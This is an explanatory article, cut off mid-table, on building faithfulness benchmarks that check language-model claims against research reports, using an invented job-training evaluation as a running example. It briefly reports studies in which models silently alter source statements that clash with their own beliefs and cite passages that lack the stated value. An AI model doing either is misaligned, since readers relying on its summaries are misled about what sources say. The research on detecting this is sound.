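# Measuring whether language-model claims are faithful to source research reports

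## What a faithfulness benchmark measures

A claim-based faithfulness benchmark tests how closely statements match a source document. A person or a program compares each statement with a specific research report and records whether the report supports it, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models and to test the programs that check the models' statements. Other people use the results to decide how far to trust a machine-written summary of a report they haven't read.

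Many people now use AI to read documents at work. An August 2026 survey by SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 41 percent of people who use AI at work every day used it to summarize long documents or reports, as did 24 percent of weekly users. The research group Epoch AI found that 39 percent of workers whose job includes reading documents use AI for at least some of that reading. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) mentions a doctor who seeks guidance in the medical literature, a lawyer who summarizes precedents and a customer-service agent who answers from company policy. Someone who reads a summary instead of the original will find it hard to notice mistakes in it. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) points out that few people have the time and expertise to check every claim.

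*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, reports that three official bodies released documents between May 2025 and April 2026 that relied partly on nonexistent research. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found at least six faulty references among its 67 academic citations. An invented reference is fairly easy to catch, because anyone who looks for the paper finds nothing. To catch a summary that misstates a real report, a reader has to open the report and find the right page.

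A user can give a model the whole report if it is short enough. For longer reports or large collections, a search program often retrieves the passages that look most relevant to the question, and the model answers with those passages in its prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model may still not use the retrieved text. In one experiment, *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced the key value in every retrieved passage, and in 35 cases the model still stated a value from memory and cited a passage that did not contain it. Someone therefore still has to compare a claim with the text, even when the claim has a citation.

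### Claims, reports and the world

The following passage is invented and will serve as a running example. No such programme or evaluation exists.

> The evaluation compared 1,200 participants in a job-training programme in one state with 1,200 controls. Employment was 48 percent among participants and 40 percent among controls. Full-time work was 36 percent among participants and 30 percent among controls (p < 0.01 for both differences). Health insurance coverage was 22 percent among participants and 20 percent among controls (p = 0.23). Childcare support may have contributed to the difference in employment.

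The controls are people outside the programme whom the evaluators compare with the participants. The letter p stands for the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the programme had no effect. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference when p is below 0.01, but not when p is 0.23.

A claim is a statement that someone can check against a source without reading the text around it. "Participants in the programme were more likely than controls to have a job" is a claim, but "They did better on this as well" is not, because a checker would need the surrounding text to learn who did better and on what. The source report is a stated version of the document that the checker compares the claim with. The version matters because authors correct and reissue their reports, and a figure that matches the draft may not match the final text.

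The report supports a claim if it states the claim or if a careful reader who accepts the report must also accept the claim. It contradicts a claim if it states or implies that the claim is false. If it does neither, the report does not settle the claim. The invented passage supports the claim about jobs in the previous paragraph and contradicts "Fewer than 40 percent of participants had a job". It does not settle "Participants earned higher hourly wages than controls", because it does not mention wages.

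A claim is faithful if it agrees with its source report, even if the report is wrong. To be factually correct, it must agree with the world. Suppose a report says that 48 percent of participants had jobs, but the evaluators misread a payroll file and the true figure is 45 percent. A summary that gives 48 percent is faithful but false, and changing the figure to 45 percent would make it true but unfaithful.

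A faithfulness benchmark marks a model down for correcting a report's mistakes, because a person who asks what the report found needs its actual findings, even if only to dispute them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models often alter source statements that conflict with the answers they would give without the source, and do so without flagging the change. In the paper's medical example, a program that extracts information from clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge.

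A model can also add something true that the source leaves out. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries. On average across the models, about 9 percent of the sentences needed knowledge from outside the document to verify. One summary credited the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The source article mentioned only his sixth green jacket, so a reader can verify the claim only by knowing that the jacket goes to the winner of the Masters.

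Models can rank in opposite orders on factual recall and on faithfulness to a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on factual questions to be answered from memory and on requests to be answered from a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus was accurate on 30.6 percent of the memory questions and 62.1 percent of the document requests, while OpenAI's o3 was accurate on 57.1 and 36.2 percent. The two sets differ in difficulty, so the gap between one model's two scores means little by itself, but the reversal in the models' order is more informative.

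Logicians and linguists call the relation behind these verdicts entailment. A text entails a claim when nobody could accept the text and consistently reject the claim. Computer scientists turned this into a task called natural language inference, in which a program reads a text and a claim and labels the pair entailment, contradiction or neutral. "Neutral" corresponds roughly to "not settled by the report". Ding and colleagues write *D* for the document, *s* for the sentence, ⊨ for "entails" and ¬ for "not". The document supports the sentence if *D* ⊨ *s* and contradicts it if *D* ⊨ ¬*s*.

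Ordinary prose rarely meets such a strict standard unless the reader adds background knowledge. Sarkar and colleagues ask whether "The cat sat on the mat" implies that an animal sat on the mat. It clearly does, but only if the reader knows that a cat is an animal. Benchmark builders have to decide how much of this background knowledge to allow.

### History

Early automatic scores for machine-written text, such as BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), count the words and short phrases that a model's output shares with a human-written reference text. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) explains that such scores miss factual errors because two summaries can share most of their wording and still differ in correctness. A summary of the job-training passage that swapped the two employment figures would contain exactly the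 same words as a correct one. Around 2020, researchers began to compare summaries with the source itself. FactCC (2020) and SummaC (2022) used entailment models to decide whether the source supported each sentence of a summary, while QAGS (2020) generated questions from the summary and compared the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. FActScore (2023) broke text into much smaller statements and labelled each one supported, not supported or irrelevant. Around the same time, researchers started to ask large language models directly for the verdict. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that the evaluator whose scores tracked human judgement most closely was commonly a language model.

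### Two tests with one name

People use the name "faithfulness benchmark" for two kinds of test. In a writing test, a model reads a document and writes a summary or an answer, and a separate grader checks the claims in that text against the document. In a classification test, a model reads a document and a set of ready-made claims, and judges whether the document supports each claim.

FACTS Grounding, the document part of the FACTS suite, is a writing test. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) and a request that calls for a long answer. Two judges, which are programs that give verdicts on claims or whole answers, then decide whether the document supports the answer. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a classification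 test, the RAND Corporation's benchmark of claims about policy reports.

In a classification test, every model judges the same claims, and the builders can make some of them hard on purpose. The score measures how well a model tells faithful claims from unfaithful ones, not how often it would write unfaithful claims itself. In a writing test, each model is checked on the claims it writes, and a vague answer gives the checker little to fault. Cheng and colleagues therefore fail answers that do not properly meet the request, even if they are well grounded. The score also depends on how good the judge is.

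Models that write more accurately also tend to be better at finding errors in text. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately 14 models wrote descriptions of people, places and other subjects in Chinese, and how precisely the same models could locate errors planted in Chinese texts. The correlation between the two was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the main reason for the correlation is that both tasks relied on facts in the model's memory. In a faithfulness test the report supplies the facts, so the correlation may well be weaker, and one score may not be a good substitute for the other.

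The link between answering well and judging well was weaker in a study that examined single questions. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 21 tasks, including mathematics, general knowledge and dialogue. The models answered questions and also judged other models' answers to the same questions. Models that answered better were generally better judges, but answering a particular question correctly made a model only slightly more likely to judge another model's answer to it correctly. Whether a judgement was correct depended heavily on whether the answer was right, because the judges approved too many answers. On average, the share of answers they approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

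A model can be good at classifying claims and still write badly. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a business claim with an impossible statistic, a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed the claim alone, they identified the specific flaw at least 95 percent of the time. Pradhan and Goley then put claims of this kind into a workplace chat with three other sources and asked for a single estimate. Across three subject areas, impossible statistics gave a source roughly 74 percent of the extra influence that valid ones did. The experiment tested how models weigh a source's credibility rather than whether they are faithful to it, but it clearly shows that models can fail to use an ability when they write that they have when they review a claim.

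In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and then on changed versions of them. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a given answer was correct, they accepted the new one and still accepted the old one.

The FACTS results cover GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as both writers and judges. As writers, they scored 69.6 and 69.9 percent on the document test, near the top of the table. As judges, they agreed with human raters on 72 and 76 percent of 320 answers. The raters had rated about 79 percent of those answers good, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them more often than either model did, but would have caught no errors. A writing test is therefore more useful for choosing a model to write summaries, and a classification test is more useful for choosing an automatic checker,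 especially if the test's claims are like the ones the checker will have to check.

### From reports to a score

Both tests go through the same steps, with some differences towards the end.

1. The builders choose the source reports and fix the version of each.
2. They obtain claims. For a classification test they write claims about the reports or edit a model's drafts. For a writing test they let the model under test write, and then turn its running text into separate claims, a step known as claim extraction.
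3. They define the verdicts closely enough for two people to apply them alike. "Childcare support raised employment" needs a rule, for instance, because the evaluators wrote only that it "may have contributed".
4. For each claim, a person or a program finds the evidence, meaning the sentences, tables or notes in the report that bear on it. With the job-training passage this takes seconds. In a report of 200 pages the result may be in a table and its qualification in an appendix.
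5. People read the claim and the evidence and give a verdict. Once they have resolved their disagreements, the verdict that the benchmark treats as correct is the gold label.
6. In a writing test every new model produces new claims, for which no gold labels exist, so a judge gives the verdicts. The builders use claims that do have gold labels to find out how often the judge is wrong. In a classification test the model under test gives the verdicts, and the builders compare them with the gold labels directly.
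7. The builders turn the verdicts into a number. For a classification test it is often the share of verdicts that match the gold labels. For a writing test it may be the unsupported rate, the share of checked claims that the report contradicts or does not settle. If a summary yields ten claims, of which the report supports eight, contradicts one and does not settle one, the unsupported rate is 20 percent.

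An error early in this sequence can be wrongly attributed to the model. Suppose a summary correctly states that childcare support may have contributed to the difference in employment, but claim extraction shortens this to "Childcare support contributed to the difference in employment". A careful judge will find that the report does not settle whether the shortened claim is true, and the model will lose a point for a sentence it got right.

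## Writing test claims from published reports

A test builder can ask a language model to draft claims about a report, derive claims from a database that holds the same results, or mark sentences that the report's authors wrote. Each method tends to produce some kinds of claim and miss others, so the choice affects which mistakes the test can detect.

### RAND's policy claims

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published its benchmark on 28 April 2026. Abdurahaman and colleagues built it because general tests, such as the exam-style Massive Multitask Language Understanding, measure factual recall and general reasoning but give a policy analyst little information about how a model will handle a technical report. They took their material from published policy documents. To produce many claims without losing quality, they had AI systems draft them and experts correct them. The systems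 had trouble writing complex, high-quality claims, and the researchers had to refine or correct the drafts substantially.

A draft claim can be accurate and still be a poor test. A model asked for claims about the job-training passage might write "Employment was 48 percent among participants", which a checker can confirm by searching for the number. An expert could replace it with "Among people with jobs, participants were more likely than controls to work full time". The report contradicts this claim, because three quarters of employed people worked full time in both groups (36 out of 48 for participants and 30 out of 40 for controls). A checker could wrongly accept the claim by comparing 36 percent with 30 percent, which are shares of everyone in each group, not just those with jobs.

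Models may also favour certain kinds of claims when they draft. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared the claims that six models picked out of AI papers with those that people picked. With a single prompt, comparisons made up 37 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's picks and 24 percent of people's. Claims about methods made up only 20 percent of its picks, against 42 percent of people's. Javaji and colleagues suspect that words such as "outperforms" make comparisons easy to spot. When the models looked for evidence, they chose the authors' own interpretation of their results less than 3 percent of the time, while people did so 14 percent of the time. These were models from 2024, and picking claims is a different task from drafting them. Still, a builder who uses model drafts should count how many there are of each kind before sending them to experts, who may edit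 the claims without noticing that none are about methods.

RAND's researchers sorted their claims into six categories of truthfulness, instead of true and false, to see how systems handle unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferred reasoning and conflicting opinions. The examples below, which are not RAND's, illustrate those four problems with the job-training passage.

| Problem | Example claim | What a careful checker would notice |
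|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assertion | The programme cost less than 5,000 dollars per participant. | The passage gives no costs. |
| Partial inaccuracy | Participants did significantly better than controls on employment, full-time work and health insurance. | The differences in employment and full-time work are statistically significant, but the difference in insurance is not. |
| Inferred reasoning | Three quarters of the participants with jobs worked full time. | The passage never gives this figure, but 36 is three quarters of 48. |
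| Conflicting opinions | Childcare support was the main reason for the difference in employment. | Suppose a later chapter quotes caseworkers who believe this and employers who credit the training. The report then records a dispute without settling it. |

A true-or-false test would give the claim about costs the same label as a claim that the report contradicts, and it would mark the claim about three outcomes as false although two thirds of it is right. An analyst would want to delete the sentence about costs but correct the one about insurance.

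The systems that Abdurahaman and colleagues tested classified 48 to 54 percent of claims correctly across the six categories. If the categories were equally common, these scores would be much better than the about 17 percent expected from random guessing. But if half the claims belonged to one category, a system could score 50 percent by always giving that answer. Readers therefore need to know how many claims were in each category to interpret such a result.

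Some mistakes also matter more than others, but overall accuracy counts them all equally. A system might wrongly classify the claim that three quarters of employed participants worked full time as stated outright in the report, when a reader has to work it out. This mistake is harmless to someone checking a summary. Wrongly accepting the claim about health insurance is more serious, because that claim could end up in a ministerial briefing.

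The researchers describe the systems as baseline configurations, so the scores reflect ordinary set-ups from before the spring of 2026. Stronger models have appeared since. The researchers recommend that others try newer reasoning models, other retrieval methods and a wider range of claim-writing methods. They also recommend adding claims that span several documents, such as claims about where two reports disagree or how a recommendation has changed over time.

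Abdurahaman and colleagues mention GraphRAG, alongside ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, among the frameworks that connect models to policy documents. Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* explains that GraphRAG uses a language model to build and summarize a graph of the entities in a collection of documents, such as programmes, agencies or places. For the job-training report, the graph might connect the programme to childcare support and childcare support to employment. These connections help with questions whose answers are spread over many documents, and Microsoft reports that GraphRAG gives more comprehensive and diverse answers than standard retrieval on large-scale tasks. Such answers can still be unfaithful to the source. If the model that builds the graph records that childcare support "contributed to" employment, it drops the evaluators' "may have" before anyone asks a question.

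### Claims from clinical-trial records

Expert correction is slow, but a database can supply thousands of claims. In *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) built the CliniFact benchmark from ClinicalTrials.gov, the United States register of clinical trials. In January 2024 they downloaded the records of 57,422 trials that had ended and posted results. They kept those that compared an experimental group with a comparison group and gave a p-value for the main outcome.

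A program then filled in a template stating that one treatment is superior, equivalent or not inferior to another in terms of a given outcome. It labelled the result positive if any p-value for that outcome was below 0.05, and negative otherwise. It paired each claim with the abstract of a publication that the trial's investigators had listed in the register. If the abstract reported the trial's results, a claim with a positive result received the label "evidence" and one with a negative result received "inconclusive". If the investigators had listed the publication only as background, the label was "not enough information". The finished set has 1,970 pairs of claims and abstracts from 992 trials.

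One claim is that a nerve block is better than an injection near the joint for pain on the day after an operation. The abstract gives average pain scores of 2.9 and 3.0 with a p-value of 0.76, so the label is "inconclusive". The same procedure would label the job-training evaluation's claim "The programme is superior to no programme in terms of employment" as "evidence" and the matching claim about health insurance as "inconclusive".

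These labels are based on the register, but the model under test is given only the abstract, which may leave out an outcome or report a different analysis of it. When two groups of reviewers read the claims and abstracts in the test set, their verdicts matched the automatic labels in 80 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues replaced the test labels with the reviewers' verdicts but kept the automatic labels for the 1,576 pairs used to train and tune models. If the automatic labels are wrong as often in those pairs as in the test set, about 300 pairs are mislabelled. The labelling rule, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, also ignores which group did better, so a trial in which patients did significantly worse on the new drug could yield a positive label.

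CliniFact has no separate category for contradiction, and its instructions to the models combined negative results with inconclusive ones. The two differ, since a p-value of 0.23 for health insurance coverage does not show that the programme had no effect. A model could do well on CliniFact without being able to tell "the evaluators found no clear difference" from "the evaluators found that participants did worse".

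The pairs labelled "not enough information" may also be too easy. In one, the claim compares topiramate with a placebo for reducing drinking, and the abstract describes a different trial of treatments for alcohol dependence. A model can label this pair correctly by detecting that the claim and abstract are about different studies. The job-training report is a harder case because it covers the right programme and the right people but leaves a claim about their wages unsettled.

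A test builder can compose claims from database records and still tie each claim to a text. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* describes CIViC-Fact, which does this with a database on cancer mutations. Each claim names a gene variant, a disease and a treatment, among other details. A curator then selects the relevant passage from the full paper. This takes more work per claim, but a reviewer who doubts a label can check it against the passage.

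### Claims that experts mark in papers

Javaji and colleagues built their benchmark, CLAIM-BENCH, from the papers themselves. Four doctoral students, all with first-author publications, read 100 AI papers. The guidelines favoured papers from 2024 that had fewer than 20 pages and no heavy mathematics. In a purpose-built program, a student highlighted a claim and then the passages that supported or contradicted it. Students could not take evidence from the abstract or introduction, so they could not back a claim with the authors' restatement of it there. In the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the claim that the new models translate better is on page 1, and the test scores that support it are on page 8.

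The students made 346 annotations, covering 331 different claims. The guidelines required them to mark every claim, major or minor, but they marked an average of only 3.3 per paper. A research paper of ten or fifteen pages almost certainly contains more testable statements. When a model picks out a genuine claim that the student did not mark, it is scored as a mistake.

A different set of annotators marked 30 of the papers again, and Javaji and colleagues compared the two sets of marks with an F1 score, which combines the share of each set's marks that also appear in the other. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.76 for claims and 0.66 for evidence, while the best model scores were 0.59 for claims (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.47 for evidence (GPT-4 Turbo). The models probably fall short of 1 partly because even trained people disagree about what counts as a claim or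 as its evidence.

Claims that experts mark in a paper have the vocabulary and complexity of real research, which CliniFact's template cannot reproduce. But these are the authors' own claims, which the paper usually supports, so anyone testing whether a model can recognize unfaithful claims still has to create some.

### Changing one detail

Test writers usually make an unfaithful claim by changing one thing in a sentence that the report supports. They might swap the participants' employment figures with those of the controls, or change "may have contributed" to "contributed". The writers know where the error is, and the claim keeps the style of the original.

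An edit may not change the verdict as the builder intends. If "Employment was 48 percent among participants" becomes "Employment was below 50 percent among participants", the new claim is still supported. Changing "in one state" to "in three states" produces a contradiction, but changing it to "in Ohio" produces a claim that the passage neither supports nor contradicts, because it does not name the state. Someone who did not make the edit should therefore check each new claim against the report and label it again.

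Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Verification Fails* that many benchmarks change only the most prominent part of a claim, so a model can pass by checking only that part. To expose this shortcut, they wrote claims in which the prominent part was right and a less prominent part was wrong. Models that had scored near the maximum on existing benchmarks accepted too many of these claims. In the job-training example, such a claim would be "In an evaluation across two states, 48 percent of participants had jobs, against 40 percent of controls". A model that looks up only the two percentages will find both and approve the claim, although the evaluation took place in one state.

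Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, took real claims from 180 papers in medicine, machine learning and language processing. They paired each unaltered claim with two versions of the relevant table or figure, one that supported the claim and one changed slightly so that it no longer did. Because each claim appears once with each verdict, a model cannot work out the verdict from the claim's wording alone.

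The pairs created a different problem, because systems could compare the two items. On the task of deciding whether a table or figure supported a claim, the best systems reached 98.1 percent, but all six top-ranked systems used the pairing. The best system that judged each item separately scored 24.3 points lower. Suppose a checker sees two copies of the job-training passage, one with a p-value of 0.23 for health insurance and one with 0.02, and knows that only one of them supports "The difference in coverage was statistically significant". It can choose the smaller number without knowing what counts as significant, which it would need to know if it saw only one copy. A person who checks a summary has one report, so the lower score is the better guide to practical use. Test builders can keep the pairs but should present the two items separately and forbid systems to compare them.

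The files can also leak the answer. Bao and Wang (2026), who entered the same competition, report in *SciTrue* that the order of items in the released files revealed the labels, and that in one instance this briefly misled their own system. Shuffling the items and giving them random names would have prevented the leak. They also reviewed individual cases and traced most of the remaining errors to wrong labels or to swaps that nobody could detect from the image. Items that every strong model gets wrong are therefore worth checking closely, because their labels may be wrong.

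### Balancing the verdicts and the difficulty

If every claim in a test has the same verdict, a model can score well by favouring that verdict. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, includes one group of claims whose gold label is always "Supported". With retrieved passages, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-5-mini on this group because it answered "Supported" more readily. GPT-5-mini's answers were more cautious, and it did not confirm a claim that quoted an exact score of 44.91 percent. On three groups with mixed labels, where both models had the full context, GPT-5-mini scored much higher, for example 0.513 to 0.213.

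Less extreme imbalances can also mislead. Of the 394 claims in CliniFact's test set, 227 are labeled "not enough information", so a program that always gave that answer would be right 57.6 percent of the time. None of the large text-generating models that Zhang and colleagues tested did that well. The best of them, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on the task, scored 53.6 percent. BioBERT, a much smaller model previously trained on biomedical text, scored 80.2 percent after similar training.

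Filtering a data set can unbalance it. SciFact is a widely used set of expert-written biomedical claims with research abstracts as sources. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) started with its 809 training claims and removed 77 that needed several documents and 284 that had no evidence and so no label. Of the 448 claims left, 296 were supported and 152 contradicted, so a program that approved every claim would score 66 percent. More importantly, the filtered set has no claims that the source leaves unsettled, so it cannot be used to test whether a checker would notice when a summary of the job-training report adds a plausible sentence about wages.

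For comparing checkers, roughly equal numbers of supported, contradicted and unsettled claims work well. Difficulty needs balancing within each verdict too. Suppose a builder makes the contradicted claims by swapping numbers and the supported ones by writing long paraphrases that draw on several pages. A model that finds long claims difficult and tends to reject them would then look as though it had a special problem with true statements. It is better to write easy and hard claims for every verdict:

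| Verdict | Easy claim | Hard claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Employment was higher among participants than among controls. | Among people with jobs, the share working full time was the same in both groups. |
| Contradicted | Full-time work was less common among participants than among controls. | Participants were significantly more likely than controls to have health insurance. |
| Not settled | The programme was cheaper than similar programmes elsewhere. | Participants with jobs were more likely than controls with jobs to have health insurance. |

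The last claim is hard because the passage has figures for jobs and for insurance, but none for insurance among people with jobs. Builders should assign difficulty levels before they run any model, using features such as the number of passages a checker needs or whether the claim calls for a calculation. If they define hard claims as the ones a particular model got wrong, that model will do badly on them by definition.

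### Using the whole report

Abstracts and executive summaries are convenient sources of claims because they are short and contain the findings that the authors consider most important. CliniFact uses only abstracts as evidence, so a model that does well on it has shown that it can check claims against texts of about 250 words. This is weak evidence that the model can check claims against a 200-page report.

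A report's summary often omits qualifications. For example, the executive summary of the job-training report might state that participants "did better on employment and health insurance", while only a table in chapter 4 gives the p-value of 0.23. If the builder writes claims from the summary alone, no claim will require the table, and a model that reads only the summary could get full marks.

A builder can divide the report into parts, such as the summary, main chapters, tables and figures, notes, and appendices, and set a number of claims for each. Every claim should carry a record of the page or table that decides its verdict. The builder can then count how many claims a model could settle from the summary alone and report the model's score on those separately. Some claims should require two places in the report, for instance a figure in a table and a note that restricts it to people who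 answered a follow-up survey. Before anyone labels the claims, the builder should set a rule for which source decides the verdict when the summary and a chapter disagree.

The choice of reports also limits how widely the results apply. Javaji and colleagues avoided long and heavily mathematical papers to focus on reasoning about text. A good score on the papers they chose may not carry over to an economic evaluation with forty pages of regression tables.

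### Running the model without the report

A model can judge some claims correctly without reading the report. The wording may reveal the verdict, common sense may suggest it, or the model may have memorized the report during training. A test builder can find out how much this matters by running a no-report control, in which the model judges each claim given only the claims and the definitions of the verdicts.

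*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes an experiment on SciFact in which models learned from the claims alone and then predicted verdicts for other claims without seeing the abstracts. They did much better than random guessing or always choosing the most common verdict. People had written SciFact's negated claims by hand, and their wording apparently gave clues to the verdict. Models trained on automatically generated claims performed much closer to chance, although a difference in style between those claims and SciFact's may explain part of the drop.

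The same thing could easily happen with the job-training report. A builder who copies supported claims from the text will keep the evaluators' cautious phrases, such as "may have contributed". If the builder writes the unfaithful claims from scratch, they may all be blunt, such as "Childcare support caused the difference". A model could then learn to treat "may" as a sign that a claim is supported. The builder can prevent this by writing some cautious claims that are unfaithful, such as "The evaluators suggested that help with transport may have contributed to the difference", and some blunt ones that are faithful, such as "Employment was higher among participants".

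The control is worth running in two ways. A large model that answers the questions without training on the claims will reveal which ones common sense or memory can settle. A small model trained on half of the claims and tested on the other half will pick up wording patterns specific to the set, which the large model has had no chance to learn.

The builder compares the model's score without the report to what guessing would achieve. Suppose there are 300 claims, 100 for each verdict. Guessing gets 100 right on average, and more than 116 only about one time in forty. If a model without the report gets 150 right, the claims alone reveal a good deal about their verdicts. The builder should also publish this score next to the score with the report, because 80 percent with the report is much weaker evidence that the model used it if the model scores 60 percent without it than if it scores 33 percent.

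Deleting every claim that the model got right would remove many sound claims, because guessing among three verdicts is right a third of the time. It is safer to run several models several times, look at the claims that nearly all of them get right, and work out why. The builder can rewrite a telltale phrase. If the models seem to have been trained on the report, the builder can switch to one published after their training ended.

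Heavy filtering would also leave a set in which common sense is usually wrong, so a model could score well by giving the opposite of the common-sense answer. It is better to write plausible claims for every verdict. Most people would expect a programme that gets people into work to increase health insurance coverage, so a model without the report will probably accept the claim "Participants were significantly more likely than controls to have health insurance", which the report contradicts. Claims like this are especially useful because they can expose the unfaithful rewriting that Zahraei and colleagues found.

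### Keeping some claims private

Published claims and their verdicts may end up in the training data of later models. A later model could then score well because it was trained on the answers, and its score in the no-report control would rise for reasons unrelated to the claims' wording. Builders can reduce this risk by publishing only a sample of the claims and keeping the rest private for scoring. The private claims should match the public ones in subject, verdict and difficulty, so that a much higher score on the public ones suggests the model was trained on them. Builders can also use a few private claims with well-established verdicts as hidden checks on the people who later label new claims.

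A private test set does not stay private forever, because testing a model over the internet sends the claims to the company that runs it. The builder should find out whether the company keeps the claims or trains on them, and should replace some of them from time to time.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) avoids the problem with a method called RIKER, which starts with a set of known facts and generates documents from them. A program can then score the answers without human labels, and a new set of documents can replace one that has leaked. Someone could do this with the job-training passage by generating new employment figures, writing them into the text and calculating which claims they support. The labels are reliable and take little work to produce, but generated documents contain only the difficulties that their designer thought of. A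 published report may have others, such as a footnote that contradicts a table or a term that changes meaning between chapters. A builder who wants to know how a model handles published reports can use generated documents as a supplement, but will still need people to write and check claims about real ones.

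## Splitting a model's text into claims that can be checked

In a writing test, one sentence of a model's text may contain four facts and the next only an opinion. Another program, usually a language model itself, has to extract the claims before a judge can give a verdict on any of them. Here is an invented summary of the job-training report:

> The results are encouraging. Participants did better than controls on employment (48 percent against 40 percent) and on full-time work. Caseworkers and employers credited childcare support and training.

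An extractor has four jobs to do on this text.

1. It picks the sentences that assert something checkable. "The results are encouraging" is the summarizer's opinion, which the report cannot settle, so the extractor leaves it out. "The evaluators called the results encouraging" would stay in, because a checker can look for the remark.
2. It resolves pronouns and supplies missing context. "They did better on full-time work as well" becomes "Participants in the job-training programme were more likely than controls to work full time".
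3. It splits compound statements. The second sentence yields "Employment was 48 percent among participants" and "Employment was 40 percent among controls".
4. It discards or flags whatever is still ambiguous. The last sentence may mean that both groups credited both things, or that caseworkers credited childcare support and employers credited training. If the report contains only the latter, the sentence is faithful on one reading and unfaithful on the other, and the extractor has no basis for choosing.

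### Claimify

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that uses a language model for each of these jobs. The model processes an answer one sentence at a time, along with some neighbouring sentences and the original question. In the selection stage, it drops the sentence, trims it to its verifiable part or passes it on unchanged.

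In the next step, disambiguation, the model checks for unclear references, such as "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings, as in the sentence about caseworkers and employers. It must also separate what a source said from what the writer added. In "The evaluators reported higher employment, highlighting the value of childcare support", the highlighting may be the evaluators' or the summarizer's. Claimify accepts a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Otherwise it sets aside the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. It set aside between 2.4 and 5.4 percent of sentences, depending on the language model used.

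Claimify then splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "Participants [in the job-training programme] were more likely than controls to work full time". Reviewers can then see which words the extractor added, which are the most likely to be wrong.

Setting ambiguous sentences aside protects a model from being blamed for a misreading, but it also leaves vague writing unchecked. A benchmark should therefore publish how many sentences the extractor dropped for each model. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) also excludes claims with unresolved ambiguity, and it prompts the extractor to give a brief reason whenever it returns no claims. An auditor can read those reasons to see whether the extractor is skipping claims it should keep.

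### Measuring the quality of extraction

Metropolitansky and Larson judge claim extractors on entailment, coverage and decontextualization. They ran Claimify and several other methods on 396 answers that Microsoft Copilot had written from web searches. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from these answers and found a factual claim in 63 percent of the sentences.

For the first of these, the model's own text has to entail each extracted claim. This check tests only whether the extractor has attributed to the model something it did not say, so it does not use the source report. Suppose the model writes in a summary that among people with jobs, the share working full time was the same in both groups. The extracted claim "The share working full time was the same in both groups" fails the check because, without the restriction to people with jobs, it does not follow from the model's sentence.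 Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model make these decisions, which differed from their own labels on 5 of 80 claims.

Coverage measures whether the claims capture the verifiable content of the text and leave out the rest. For example, the sentence "The encouraging figures show employment of 48 percent among participants and 40 percent among controls" contains one unverifiable element, the opinion, and two verifiable ones, the numbers. An extractor that returns "The figures were encouraging" and "Employment differed between the groups" has correctly treated the sentence as checkable, but it has kept the opinion and lost both numbers. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore score each element separately. They report a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for verifiable and unverifiable elements.

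Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that readers can understand it on its own, without changing what it meant in the text. People find it hard to tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the missing context affects the verdict. A language model writes a fuller version of the claim, with as much context as it can add. A search program looks for evidence for the claim and for the fuller version, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports each one.

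Suppose the job-training report also describes a pilot in which 55 percent of participants had jobs, and a summary mentions this correctly. If the extractor returns "Fifty-five percent of participants had jobs", a search may find the 48 percent from the main evaluation, and the judge will reject the claim. The judge accepts it once "in the pilot" is restored, so the extractor dropped context that mattered. Metropolitansky and Larson also count it as a failure if both versions pass but the evidence for the short one does not support the full one, since the correct verdict then rests on the wrong evidence.

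The table compares the four methods that extract claims, all run with GPT-4o. VeriScore selects, splits and rewrites in a single prompt. DnD also uses a single prompt, but only to split and rewrite, while SAFE does these two steps with a separate prompt for each. Neither DnD nor SAFE has instructions for sentences without factual claims.

| Method | Claims | Entailed by the text | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out | Coverage (macro F1) | Context adequate (Google search) |
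|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
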